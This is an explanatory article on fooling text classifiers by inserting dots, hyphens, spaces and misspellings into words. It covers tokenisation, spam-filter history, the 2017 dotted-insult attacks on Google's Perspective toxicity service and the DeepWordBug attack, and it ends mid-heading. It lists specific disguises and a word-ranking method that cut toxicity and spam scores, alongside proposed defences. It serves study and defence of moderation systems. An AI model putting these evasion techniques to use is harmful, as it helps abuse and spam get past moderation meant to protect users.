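# Inserting punctuation and symbols into words to mislead text classifiers

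## How a classifier reads a word, and what an inserted symbol changes

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments, mail providers use them to catch spam, and companies use them to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones. A writer can sometimes mislead a classifier by putting a dot, a hyphen or an invisible character inside the word that reveals the text's category. If "terrible" becomes "ter-rible", a person still reads it easily, but the classifier may receive something with no visible connection to the original word. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) treats deliberate misspelling as a safety problem because people use it to get hate speech and unwanted mail past moderation tools and filters.

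Whether an inserted symbol misleads a classifier depends largely on how software splits the text into units before the trained part of the classifier processes it.

### From text to label

The software first converts the text to a standard form, a step called normalisation. It may turn capitals into lower case, strip accents, delete certain symbols or replace them with spaces. A program called a tokeniser then divides the text into tokens, the units the model receives. A token can be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte (one of the 256 values in which computers store text).

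The model next converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. It stores one embedding for every token in its vocabulary, which is a fixed list. The translation models in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) used 620 numbers per token. A classifier combines the embeddings of all the tokens in the text and computes a score for each category. The category with the highest score becomes the label.

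The lookup doesn't pass a word's spelling to the network. If "terrible" is entry 4 in a vocabulary of whole words, the network receives only the embedding stored at entry 4. An altered spelling can therefore affect the classifier's output only if it changes which embeddings the network receives.

A word-dictionary model is a classifier whose vocabulary consists of whole words. New names, compounds and typos appear all the time, but the vocabulary is limited. Sennrich and colleagues report that neural translation models of their day typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. A word outside the vocabulary has no embedding, and the model can't process it without one. Designers therefore add an unknown token, often abbreviated UNK, which stands in for every such word. The network receives the same input for a rare surname, a typo and "ter-rible". Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018),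 in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, note that the shared embedding is probably very different from that of the word it replaces, which is why the label can change.

Classifiers without neural networks also need a way to handle unfamiliar words. The spam filter that the programmer Paul Graham described in *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) stored, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. Graham gave words that weren't in the filter's records a probability of 0.4, a value he found by trial and error. He reasoned that spam words tend to be familiar, so a new word probably doesn't indicate spam.

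### Cutting words into pieces

Subword models have vocabularies of common words and shorter pieces, and they avoid most unknown words by building them from the pieces. Sennrich and colleagues tested this on German. Their training text contained 1.75 million distinct words, but a separate test text had 1,079 unknown tokens. Byte-pair encoding, the subword method they proposed, reduced that number to zero with about 63,000 pieces. Splitting text into single characters also left no unknown tokens and needed only about 3,000 symbols, but it lengthened the training text from 100 million tokens to 550 million, compared with 112 million for byte-pair encoding.

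Byte-pair encoding began in 1994 as a way to compress files. Sennrich and colleagues' version starts with single characters and a symbol that marks the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for as many rounds as the designer chooses. From the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it learns to join "r" to the end-of-word mark, then "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", then "e" to the word-final "r". Applied in the same order, these joins turn "lower", which is not on the list, into "low" and "er". GPT models run this procedure on bytes instead of characters, as Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*. Since every text consists of bytes, such a vocabulary can represent any input.

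BERT, a Google language model that later researchers adapted to many classification tasks, splits text using a method called WordPiece. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes its steps. After cleaning the text, the software splits it at spaces and punctuation marks, and treats each mark as a separate word. Within each word, the tokeniser takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, then repeats this on the rest of the word. Two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. For example, "john johanson's" may become john, johan, ##son, an apostrophe, and s.

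WordPiece still has an unknown token, which replaces the whole word if the tokeniser reaches letters that match no vocabulary entry, even if earlier parts of the word matched. Song and colleagues give the example of a small vocabulary whose entries include a, ##b, ##c and ##dz. The tokeniser splits "abcdz" into a, ##b, ##c and ##dz. In "abcd", it matches a, ##b and ##c but has no entry for the remaining "d", so the whole string becomes a single unknown token.

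The Unigram method works in the opposite direction from byte-pair encoding. It begins with far more pieces than the designer wants, estimates how probable each one is, discards the least probable, and repeats until the list is short enough, according to *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenisation. Taku Kudo, who introduced the method in *Subword Regularization* (2018), treats the pieces as independent of one another. The probability of cutting a text into the pieces x₁, x₂, …, x_M is then a plain product:

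P(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_M)

The tokeniser can choose the split whose pieces have the largest product of probabilities. Kudo's final vocabulary keeps every character that occurs in the training text, so a word can always be split into single characters.

Character-aware models, such as the byte-level ByT5, take characters or bytes directly and need no list of words. *ByT5* (2021) compares the model with mT5, a subword model of similar design, on text with several kinds of artificial noise, and mT5 lost more accuracy under every kind. But capital letters with a space after each one, a style close to some of the spam discussed below, severely hurt performance when the models had not seen it in training. Character and byte sequences are also long, and much later work has gone into shortening them inside the model. *MrT5* (2024) lists several such designs, among them Charformer, which pools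 neighbouring bytes by a learned score, and the Byte Latent Transformer, which the paper describes as scaling more efficiently than subword models.

### "Ter-rible", worked by hand

Suppose a word-dictionary model has six entries: 0 for the unknown token, 1 for "the", 2 for "film", 3 for "was", 4 for "terrible" and 5 for "wonderful". The sentence "the film was terrible" becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. The encoding of "the film was ter-rible" depends on the cleaning rule.

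| Treatment of the hyphen | Text after cleaning | Entries looked up |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | the film was terrible | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Turned into a space | the film was ter rible | 1, 2, 3, 0, 0 |
| Left in place | the film was ter-rible | 1, 2, 3, 0 |

Deleting the hyphen restores the original word and undoes the attack. Replacing it with a space leaves two unfamiliar words, and keeping it leaves one, assuming the tokeniser splits only at spaces. In both of these cases the network no longer receives entry 4, the only one in the sentence that carried an opinion.

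Real filters have used all of these treatments, sometimes in combination. Graham's first filter counted letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs as parts of a word and treated nearly everything else as a gap, so "ter-rible" was one token but "ter.rible" was two. The filter also skipped comments in HTML, the code behind formatted email, without treating them as gaps, so a word that a spammer had split with a hidden comment was rejoined. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham later made the exclamation mark part of a word, which turned "ter!rible" from two tokens into one, and kept full stops and commas only between digits, to preserve prices and internet addresses. The same symbol can therefore affect classifiers differently, depending on a line or two of cleaning code that users rarely see.

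Deleting all hyphens can create errors because ordinary writing needs punctuation inside words. Deletion turns "well-known" into "wellknown", which a small dictionary may lack, and "re-sign" into "resign", which means nearly the opposite. Deleting apostrophes causes similar problems, such as turning "we're" into "were".

If a WordPiece model's vocabulary contains "the", "film", "was", "terrible", "ter", "rib", "##le" and the hyphen, the unaltered "terrible" in the same sentence matches its own entry and remains one token. In the altered version, the software first splits the word at the hyphen into "ter", "-" and "rible". The first two are in the vocabulary, but "rible" is not, so the software takes the longest match, "rib", and covers the rest with "##le". The network receives four known tokens instead of one. As before, it doesn't receive the embedding of "terrible", and it learned the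 embedding of "rib" from sentences about subjects such as bones and barbecues.

If ##le were removed from the vocabulary, "rible" would become unknown. "ter" and the hyphen would not be affected, because the hyphen splits the original word into three and the rule applies to each one separately. In practice, words made of English letters seldom become unknown, because subword vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries and normally include the single letters.

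Byte-pair encoding builds its fragments differently. Suppose it has learned seven joins, in this order: e+r, l+e, b+le, i+ble, t+er, ter+r, terr+ible. Applied to "terrible", they rebuild the whole word. (The end-of-word mark makes no difference here.) In "ter-rible", the first five joins produce ter, -, r, ible, but the hyphen blocks the sixth because "ter" and "r" are no longer adjacent. Moving the hyphen one letter to the right, to "terr-ible", gives terr, -, ible. The position of the symbol therefore affects what a subword model receives, whereas a word-dictionary model that keeps the hyphen returns the same unknown token for both spellings.

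To illustrate the Unigram method with invented probabilities, suppose each single character has 0.01, "terrible" 0.001, "ter" and "ible" 0.002 each, "le" 0.004 and "rib" 0.0005. The intact word scores 0.001 as one piece. The next most probable split, ter + r + ible, scores 0.002 × 0.01 × 0.002, or 0.00000004, which is 25,000 times lower. The hyphen in "ter-rible" rules out the whole word, and the letters "rible" can then be split into r + ible (0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002) or rib + le (0.0005 × 0.004 = 0.000002). The first split is ten times as probable, so the model receives ter, -, r, ible.

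A character model, by contrast, receives t, e, r, r, i, b, l, e for the original word and t, e, r, -, r, i, b, l, e for the altered one, so it still gets all eight letters in order. A byte model receives the altered word as the numbers 116, 101, 114, 45, 114, 105, 98, 108, 101, where 45 is the hyphen. The hyphen can still mislead these models because it interrupts letter sequences that the network learned in training and shifts everything after it by one place. But a network can learn to use the intact letters as evidence of the original word.

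Inserting ordinary punctuation into a word produces the unknown token in word-dictionary models, unless cleaning removes the mark first. It seldom does so in subword models, because their vocabularies include the common marks and the letters on either side nearly always match some piece. The harm in a subword model comes from the fragments, whose embeddings belong to other words and contexts. A rare symbol can still produce the unknown token, since WordPiece, as Song and colleagues specify it, maps any punctuation mark missing from its vocabulary to that token.

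### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Gao and colleagues set out the usual terms for such attacks, where F is the classifier, x is the original text and x′ is the altered text. An untargeted attack aims for any change of label, F(x′) ≠ F(x), while a targeted attack aims for a particular label t, so that F(x′) = t. When the only labels are spam and not spam, the two aims are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

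In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its internal numbers, and can calculate which words matter most. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and look at the outputs. Gao and colleagues consider this the more realistic situation, since companies usually run their classifiers on their own servers. How much a black-box attacker learns depends heavily on the kind of output. If a service returns a score, and the score for "toxic" drops from 0.93 to 0.88 after the attacker inserts one hyphen, they know the hyphen helped and can build on that change. If the service returns only a label, they can't tell whether a change helped until the label flips.

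Spammers often had less than that to work with. Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* describes two ways spammers could get feedback. One was to open an account inside the target organisation and send test messages to it. The other was to include a web bug, a hidden link that contacts the spammer's server when a person or program opens the message. A web bug could not prove that a person had read the message or that the filter had let it through.

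The altered text should also still convey its meaning to a human reader. Researchers usually approximate this with edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. "Ter-rible" is at distance 1 from "terrible", and "t-e-r-r-i-b-l-e" is at distance 7. Swapping two neighbouring letters gives a distance of 2. Edit distance is a crude measure of readability, because changing "good" to "food" changes the meaning but counts the same as inserting a harmless hyphen. Text with inserted punctuation is usually easier to read than its edit distance suggests, because the original letters stay in order and readers can skip the added symbols. Researchers then report after-attack accuracy, the share of test texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker has altered them.

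### Origin in email spam

The trick is older than neural classifiers. When spam filters looked for keywords, senders put commas, spaces and exclamation marks into those words, as eWeek recalled in a review of 2003. Graham-Cumming (2003), in *The Spammer's Compendium*, called the practice "Lost in Space" and gave examples including "M O R T G A G E" and "F*R*E*E". His own filter, POPFile, merged the letters back into words before classifying the message. Wittel and Wu later classed word splitting separately from letter substitutions such as "V1agra", because splitting interferes with how text is divided into tokens. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, examined 28 million spam messages from July 2003 to April 2004 and found some kind of trickery in 80% of them, with simple devices such as asterisks, spaces and accents in 20%. It is doubtful that such tricks helped the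 senders much. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, since legitimate senders almost never write "V1agra", and that even a lone letter S in a subject line had reached 0.9427. Brian Hayes, who read through some 10,000 spam messages for American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007), collected 113 spellings of the drug's name and noticed that his filter still sent nearly all of them to the junk folder. But these filters kept adding new words to their tables as mail came in, which a neural model with a fixed word dictionary cannot do. To such a model, "ter-rible" remains an unknown word, however often it turns up, until someone rebuilds the vocabulary and trains the model again.

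## Dots inside insults: the 2017 test of Google's Perspective

Perspective is an online service that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google unit, developed it with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. A website's software sends a comment to the service and gets back a number from 0 to 1. The number estimates how likely readers are to find the comment so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that they would leave the discussion. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, describe how the developers trained it: they took millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate each one on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". (An API is an interface through which other programs use a service.)

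Wikipedia used the scores to study its editors' discussion pages. The New York Times planned to use the service to flag abusive comments for its human moderators, and *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that the newspaper shared 16 million moderated comments with the project. Other tools could warn people before they posted, sort a moderator's queue, or publish comments below a certain score without anyone reading them. In the last case, an insult with a low score would go straight online. On its website, Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against leaving moderation to the software because the models made too many errors and couldn't detect patterns of toxicity they had not seen before.

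### Nine phrases from the demonstration site

Jigsaw opened a public demonstration site on 23 February 2017, according to the University of Washington, where Hosseini and colleagues worked. They tested it the next day. The site offered sample comments on climate change, Brexit and the US election, each with a percentage score. They chose nine that scored between 79% and 91% and altered the insulting words by hand. They could see the scores but had no access to the model or its training data, which made this a black-box attack.

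In five of the phrases, the only change was the insertion of dots. The score for "They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" fell from 86% to 2% when "stupid" became "st.upid". One dot in "idiots" lowered the score for "If they voted for Hilary they are idiots" from 90% to 12%, and "mo.ron" lowered another phrase's score from 80% to 13%. The other two phrases needed two dots each and ended at 15% and 11%. In a sixth phrase, spaces between the letters of "Screw" lowered the score from 79% to 17%.

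Two other phrases contained misspellings but no added symbols. "Idiiot" lowered one score from 84% to 20%, and "stuipd" lowered the other from 89% to 17%. The ninth phrase mixed both methods, with "idiiots", "nationaalists" and "l.ies", and went from 80% to 17%. The dotted phrases ended with lower scores than the misspelled ones, but the words and sentences also differed, so the test doesn't show which method was stronger.

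The 2017 test also gives no success rate. Hosseini and colleagues published the alterations that worked but not how many failed, and they noted that Perspective was "somewhat robust" to phrases whose toxic words they had altered at random. They varied the errors for demonstration and did not search for the most damaging one.

### Why so many words scored 34%

Hosseini and colleagues noticed that most misspelled and random words received the same score, 34%. They listed this as a sign of robustness, but it is also the expected result for a model that looks up whole words in a dictionary. Such a model would convert "idiiot" and a random string of letters, each entered alone, to the same unknown token and return identical scores. A character-aware model would receive different letters each time, so there is no obvious reason its scores would match. The exceptions also fit a dictionary model,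 because a large vocabulary may include some common typos.

An apparent default score of 34% would also help an attacker, since it is far below the scores of the original insults. The altered phrases scored even lower, between 2% and 20%, presumably because the words around the insult were harmless. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect in a hate-speech detector they could inspect. The detector had learned to associate the unknown token with harmless text.

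Nobody outside Google could inspect Perspective in the same way. The developers published research models and data, but they trained the live service on additional comments that they did not release. Later descriptions suggest but do not confirm that it used a word dictionary. The fact sheet on Perspective in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) lists a convolutional neural network, which looks for short patterns in a sequence, but does not describe its vocabulary. Wunderlin (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection*, cites Rieder and Skop as reporting that a production version used GloVe, which produces embeddings for whole words, but does not say whether that version was running in February 2017. The most direct test would have been to put "idiiot", "id.iot" and a random string into the same sentence and compare the scores, but the published examples include only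 one alteration of each phrase.

Wunderlin found a similar pattern in the scores that Perspective's German model gave for attacks on people's identity. After Wunderlin replaced letters with digits in 2,550 texts, 1,155 of them scored exactly 0.070573. With a space after every letter, 1,655 did. Wunderlin took this score to be a default value. However, when Wunderlin removed all the spaces, more than 1,500 texts scored 0.702169, so the model can't have had a single default for everything it failed to recognise.

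### Reusable alterations and false alarms

An alteration that lowered the score of one phrase was likely to work in other phrases containing the same word. A fixed vocabulary would produce this, because "st.upid" gives the network the same tokens in any sentence. This also makes the attack much easier, because someone can work out a list of altered insults once, on a public demonstration page, and use it on every website that relies on the service. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly fail the filter, but a user who already has a working list doesn't need to experiment.

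They also proposed adversarial training and a spell checker, but they doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word and expected that a spell checker might increase false alarms.

Perspective also produced false alarms. Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to the same nine phrases, which turned most of the insults into denials, but the scores fell by only 6 to 15 percentage points and all stayed between 65% and 84%. "They're not stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" scored 74%, while the version that called people "st.upid" scored 2%. Both errors make sense if the score depended much more on which words the network recognised than on how the sentence used them.

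The problem with negation lasted for years. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2023), in *Not-in-Perspective*, found that the first of the negated phrases still scored 0.80. They also built two larger sets, of 382 and 418 comments, by inserting "not" before toxic words, and counted any score below 0.5 as correct. Perspective's accuracy was 0.003, or about one comment in each set. This figure probably understates how well Perspective handled negation because, as Alexiou and Mertoguno acknowledge, their method negated only the words that most affected the score, and other highly toxic words could remain.

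### Later scores for the same phrases

Gröndahl and colleagues ran the altered phrases through Perspective again in 2018 and got much higher scores. They concluded that Google had updated the service. The table shows their results beside the 2017 results, with percentages converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

| Altered words | Alteration | 2017: original, altered | 2018: original, altered | Drop in 2018 |
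|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | Repeated letter | 0.84, 0.20 | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.01 |
| stuipd | Swapped letters | 0.89, 0.17 | 0.88, 0.82 | 0.06 |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | Repeated letters, one dot | 0.80, 0.17 | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.05 |
| S c r e w | Spaces | 0.79, 0.17 | 0.90, 0.78 | 0.12 |
| i.diots, un.educated | Dots | 0.90, 0.15 | 0.98, 0.79 | 0.19 |
| id.iots | Dot | 0.90, 0.12 | 0.99, 0.70 | 0.29 |
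| mo.ron | Dot | 0.80, 0.13 | 0.96, 0.64 | 0.32 |
| st.upid, ig.norant | Dots | 0.91, 0.11 | 0.97, 0.53 | 0.44 |
| st.upid | Dot | 0.86, 0.02 | 0.92, 0.38 | 0.54 |

By 2018, the two misspellings had almost stopped working, but the dots still had some effect. Dots alone lowered the toxicity scores of five phrases by an average of 0.77 in 2017 and 0.36 in 2018. The dots may have kept more of their effect because hardly anyone types "st.upid" by accident, whereas people do mistype "stupid" as "stuipd", so that spelling turns up in training comments. Even so, only one of the nine altered phrases still scored under 0.40, the threshold below which Perspective labelled a comment as unlikely to be toxic.

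The improvement may not extend to other alterations, since by then the nine phrases had been public for more than a year and Perspective accepted corrections from its users. (Hosseini and colleagues had pointed out that attackers could abuse this feature by submitting false ratings.) Gröndahl and colleagues brought the scores of all nine phrases back below 0.40 by deleting the spaces between words and adding "love".

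Scores from different years are also hard to compare. An April 2018 update to ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a blog post critical of Perspective, reported that the demonstration site had lowered all its scores without a fundamental change to the model. The unaltered phrase about warmer weather scored 0.86 in 2017 and 0.92 in 2018, and Wunderlin got 0.72 for it in 2022. The difference between the scores of an original and its altered version on the same date is therefore more informative than the altered score alone.

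Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, also report that the 2017 alterations "now" receive high scores, though they give no figures. Their "now" probably means 2019, because although they posted the paper in May 2025, its newest references date from 2019 and they last opened one of the cited web pages on 1 May 2019. Perspective could evidently recognise the old examples and still fail on a simple new one. When Kahu and Ahuja replaced every space in a collection of tweets with an underscore, 78.5% of the tweets moved from the band they defined as toxic, 0.66 and above, into a lower one.

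### Matching disguised words to a list

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and repair the text before scoring it. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) tried this in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*. Their filter searches each comment for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms, allowing for look-alike characters, repeated letters, and punctuation or spaces inside a word. It replaces each disguised term it finds with the plain spelling, changing "St.upid" to "stupid", for example, and then sends the corrected comment to Perspective.

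They took 24 comments with scores above 60% from the demonstration site and generated 1,000 variants of each at two levels of corruption, 50% and 99%, for a total of 48,000. The program changed only the toxic terms. When it altered a character, it substituted a look-alike 60% of the time, inserted a separator such as a dot, comma or space 30% of the time, and repeated the letter 10% of the time. At the lower level, "stupid and ignorant" could become "st.VPId and ignor@Nt". At the higher level, one result was "s7uuupi-d, and 1g,Nooooora,n t", which a person may struggle to read.

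By September 2017, Perspective gave nearly all of the original comments scores close to 1. Without the filter, the variants' average score was about 0.5 or lower for 18 of the 24 comments at 50% corruption and for 22 at 99%. With the filter, the average was within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments at 50% and for 20 at 99%. The largest remaining drop was 0.26, and every comment's average stayed above 0.7. Most of the edits were substitutions, so these results don't isolate the effect of inserted punctuation.

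The filter roughly doubled the running time, partly because each comment went to two separate web services, one for the filter and one for Perspective, with network delays at both.

The larger reservation is that the filter was given the words it would have to find. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano made its list by running every word of the 24 original comments through Perspective and keeping those that scored above 50%. The resulting 23 terms included "idiots" and "stupid", but also "nationalists" and "an abortion". The disguises gave the filter an advantage too, because the program that generated them and the filter both drew on the same earlier work by Rojas-Galeano. The restored scores show that the method can undo familiar disguises of listed words, but not how it would handle an insult missing from the list. The test of disguised words also included no harmless comments, so it couldn't measure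 how often the filter would find an insult where there was none.

A list can also go out of date quickly. For negated insults, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano used a second filter that deleted phrases such as "not idiots". It lowered the scores of most of the 24 negated comments to below 0.5, but some stayed higher because they contained words such as "dishonest" and "short-sighted". These words were not on the list because Perspective did not score them as toxic when the study began in February 2017, but by September it did.

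## Turning important words into unknown words: DeepWordBug, 2018

In the 2017 test of Perspective, people read each comment and picked the insult to disguise. It is harder to guess which words matter in other kinds of text, such as news stories that a classifier sorts by topic. Gao and colleagues at the University of Virginia wrote a program, DeepWordBug, that finds those words by querying the classifier and then misspells them. They presented a short version of the work at a security workshop in May 2018. In that version, the attack lowered accuracy from 99% to around 40% on a collection of spam and ordinary email, and from 87% to about 26% on film reviews, according to the research group's project page, QData's *Blackbox Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences*. The results below come from the longer paper, which covers eight collections of text.

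The attack is black-box, but it needs the classifier's scores, not just its labels. The program first ranks the words by how much the classifier relies on them. It then misspells them, starting from the top, until it reaches a fixed limit on edit distance.

### Ranking the words

To rank the words, the program replaces one of them at a time with the unknown token and records how far the score falls. Gao and colleagues call this difference the Replace-1 score. For the word xᵢ in a text of n words, it is

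R1S(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, unknown, …, xₙ)

Here F is the classifier's score for the label it gave the original text. A large positive result means the label depended heavily on that word. An outsider who can't enter the unknown token directly could probably get the same effect by replacing the word with a nonsense string. Ranking the words in a 190-word email, the average length in the spam collection, takes 191 queries, one for the original and one for each word.

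Gao and colleagues also tried three scores based on word order. The Temporal Head Score compares the text up to and including the word with the text before it. The Temporal Tail Score compares the text from the word onwards with the text after it. The Combined Score adds the head score to the tail score multiplied by a weight that the attacker chooses.

### A classifier that adds up words

A very simple classifier shows why one misspelling can be enough to change a label. Suppose it assigns each word a number, adds the numbers, and labels a review favourable if the total is above zero. In "a terrible film nicely shot", "terrible" counts for −3.0 and the other four words add up to +0.6. The total is −2.4, so the classifier labels the review hostile. The table shows the total when each word in turn is replaced by the unknown token, for two possible values of that token.

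| Word made unknown | Its value | Total if unknown = −0.2 | Total if unknown = −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | −3.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| a | 0.0 | −2.6 | −3.4 |
| film | +0.1 | −2.7 | −3.5 |
| shot | +0.1 | −2.7 | −3.5 |
| nicely | +0.4 | −3.0 | −3.8 |

An unknown token scores −0.2, so misspelling "terrible" raises the total to +0.4 and flips the label. Misspelling any other word lowers the total, so an attacker choosing one word at random would fail four times out of five.

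If the unknown token is worth −1.0, misspelling "terrible" still removes most of the hostility, but the total rises only to −0.4, so the label doesn't change. Further misspellings can't help, because each would replace a word worth zero or more with another −1.0. The four remaining words add up to +0.6, so the label flips only if the unknown token is worth more than −0.6. Whether the attack succeeds therefore depends partly on what the classifier has learned about unknown words.

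Gao and colleagues' four scores would all rank "terrible" first here, because a word adds the same amount wherever it appears. A recurrent network reads words in order and carries information forward, so a word's effect depends on its neighbours and the four scores can rank words differently.

### Misspelling within a budget

The program can misspell a word by swapping two neighbouring letters ("Comptuer"), substituting a random letter ("Computnr"), deleting a letter ("Compter") or inserting one ("Comnputer"). In the main experiments, the maximum edit distance was 30, enough for 30 substitutions or 15 swaps. As Gao and colleagues describe the procedure, the program keeps making edits until it reaches this limit, without checking whether the label has already changed, so it may misspell more words than necessary.

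Later researchers often use the version in TextAttack, a software library that grew out of the same group's work. This version tries all four edits on each word and keeps the most damaging one. It also skips very common words such as "the" and never alters a word twice. Newer DeepWordBug results therefore often come from a slightly different attack than the 2018 figures.

### Results on eight collections

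Gao and colleagues attacked two kinds of classifier. The first was a word-dictionary model built on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that read each text in both directions. The second was a nine-layer convolutional network (CNN) that read characters. For the CNN, the program ranked single characters instead of words and replaced the chosen ones with spaces.

The table gives accuracy in percent with a budget of 30. The attack columns use the ranking method that lowered each model's accuracy most on average, which was Temporal Tail for the LSTM and Replace-1 for the CNN.

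| Collection and task | Average words | LSTM: before | LSTM: random words | LSTM: attack | CNN: before | CNN: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, 4 topics | 41 | 90.5 | 89.3 | 21.3 | 90.0 | 30.8 |
| Amazon reviews, 5 ratings | 83 | 62.0 | 61.1 | 17.0 | 61.1 | 25.6 |
| Amazon reviews, 2 classes | 83 | 95.5 | 93.9 | 42.6 | 95.2 | 46.4 |
| DBPedia, 14 categories | 54 | 98.7 | 95.2 | 28.5 | 98.4 | 74.9 |
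| Yahoo! Answers, 10 topics | 85 | 73.4 | 65.7 | 26.5 | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| Yelp reviews, 5 ratings | 131 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 20.8 | 63.5 | 27.6 |
| Yelp reviews, 2 classes | 130 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 34.5 | 95.3 | 42.8 |
| Enron email, spam or not | 190 | 96.4 | 67.8 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 76.4 |

On average, the LSTM lost 68% of its original accuracy and the CNN lost 48%. These losses are relative, so the fall from 98.7% to 28.5% on DBPedia counts as 71%. The LSTM lost only about 7% when the misspelled words were chosen at random, so most of the loss came from choosing the right words.

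The ranking method also mattered. The Temporal Head Score lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 44%, but on the CNN it and random choice each lowered accuracy by 11%. Gao and colleagues also tried a white-box ranking based on gradients, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in an embedding. They reported that it lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 16% on average, but that average includes a 10% loss on AG's News that doesn't match the accuracies printed beside it. Those accuracies give a 46% loss on AG's News and a 21% average. Even with the correction, the black-box rankings did far more damage. This is probably because a misspelling replaces a word's whole embedding with the unknown token's, rather than changing it slightly, and Replace-1 measures the effect of exactly that replacement.

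Ranking matters most when the attacker can change only some of the words. In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), Yoo, Morris and colleagues attacked BERT by replacing words with synonyms, and let the program go through the whole text if necessary. With one source of synonyms, on Yelp reviews, the attack succeeded on 92.3% of texts when it ranked words by the effect of making each one unknown, and on 72.3% when it took them in random order. With another source, the figures were 55.3% and 53.9%. Deleting each word to measure its importance worked about as well as making it unknown.

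A budget of 30 is generous for short texts. It covers about 16% of the words in the Enron emails, but the average AG's News item has only 41 words, so the program could misspell nearly three quarters of them. In one published example, a business email about gas pipelines, the program altered 14 of the 23 words the classifier received, producing strings such as "ststem" and "caethage". The email's spam score rose from 0.00 to 1.00. The CNN attack was proportionally lighter, since 30 characters are only 4% or 5% of the average text.

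Gao and colleagues argue that people can still read such text, and cite research in which swapped letters slowed readers by about 11%. That is a reasonable defence of a few typos, but a weaker one of 14 in 23 words. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), annotators who compared long articles often failed to identify the versions that DeepWordBug had altered, but once they knew about the attack and read carefully, they located the changes with 96% accuracy. Misspellings may preserve meaning better than synonyms do. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tested newer models and found that TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, changed more answers than DeepWordBug on one collection, but had substantially fewer successes after checks that the correct answer had stayed the same.

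Rejecting uncertain classifications would have caught few of the successful attacks on the Enron classifier, because in 90% of them it gave the wrong label a probability above 0.9. Keeping the classifier private would not have been enough either. Gao and colleagues created altered texts using one LSTM and tested them on others with different designs and embeddings, and accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. An attacker could therefore prepare texts on their own model without querying the target.

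### Why the type of misspelling and the dictionary size hardly mattered

A word-dictionary model receives the same unknown token for "Texm", "Tem" and "Tezam". Accordingly, Gao and colleagues found that substitution, deletion and insertion were about equally effective. Swapping was less effective because each swap uses two units of the budget.

The exception is a misspelling that happens to be another word. Gao and colleagues considered this rare, since there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters and a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words, or at most one for every 160,000 strings. This ratio probably understates the risk, because a string one letter away from a real word is more likely to be a word than a random string is. Short words are especially likely to turn into other words, as when "was" becomes "war" or "film" becomes "fill". QData later added an edit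 that replaces a letter with a look-alike character from another alphabet or symbol set, and described it as the best performing edit. It adds one to the edit distance and almost never produces another word.

Dictionary size made little difference either. Gao and colleagues trained four LSTMs with dictionaries of 5,000 to 20,000 words, and the attack lowered their accuracy by similar amounts. A larger dictionary contains more real words, most of them rare, but it is hardly more likely to contain "terribxle". The words that decide a label also tend to be common enough to be in the smallest dictionary, so the attack has the same targets in each case.

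The character CNN has no unknown words, so it lost accuracy for a different reason. The inserted spaces broke up letter sequences it had learned. In one AG's News item, replacing a letter in "could" and another in "reform" with spaces changed the label of a story about a Saudi trial from world news to science and technology. In another, the program replaced full stops in "u.n." with spaces, and the model classified a report on Sudan as sports. A character model can therefore be sensitive to punctuation that a word model never receives.

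Subword models are also vulnerable, although ordinary misspellings rarely give them an unknown token. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of how people and models judge long answers to questions, tested DeepWordBug on a classifier based on ModernBERT, a newer BERT-style model. The attack changed the classifier's prediction on 25% of 1,416 test items, compared with 15.6% for TextFooler. The classifier was right only about 65% of the time on unaltered text, so many of its predictions may have been easy to change. The texts altered to fool it also reduced the performance of the much larger GPT-4o by about a tenth.

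### When "unknown" points towards spam

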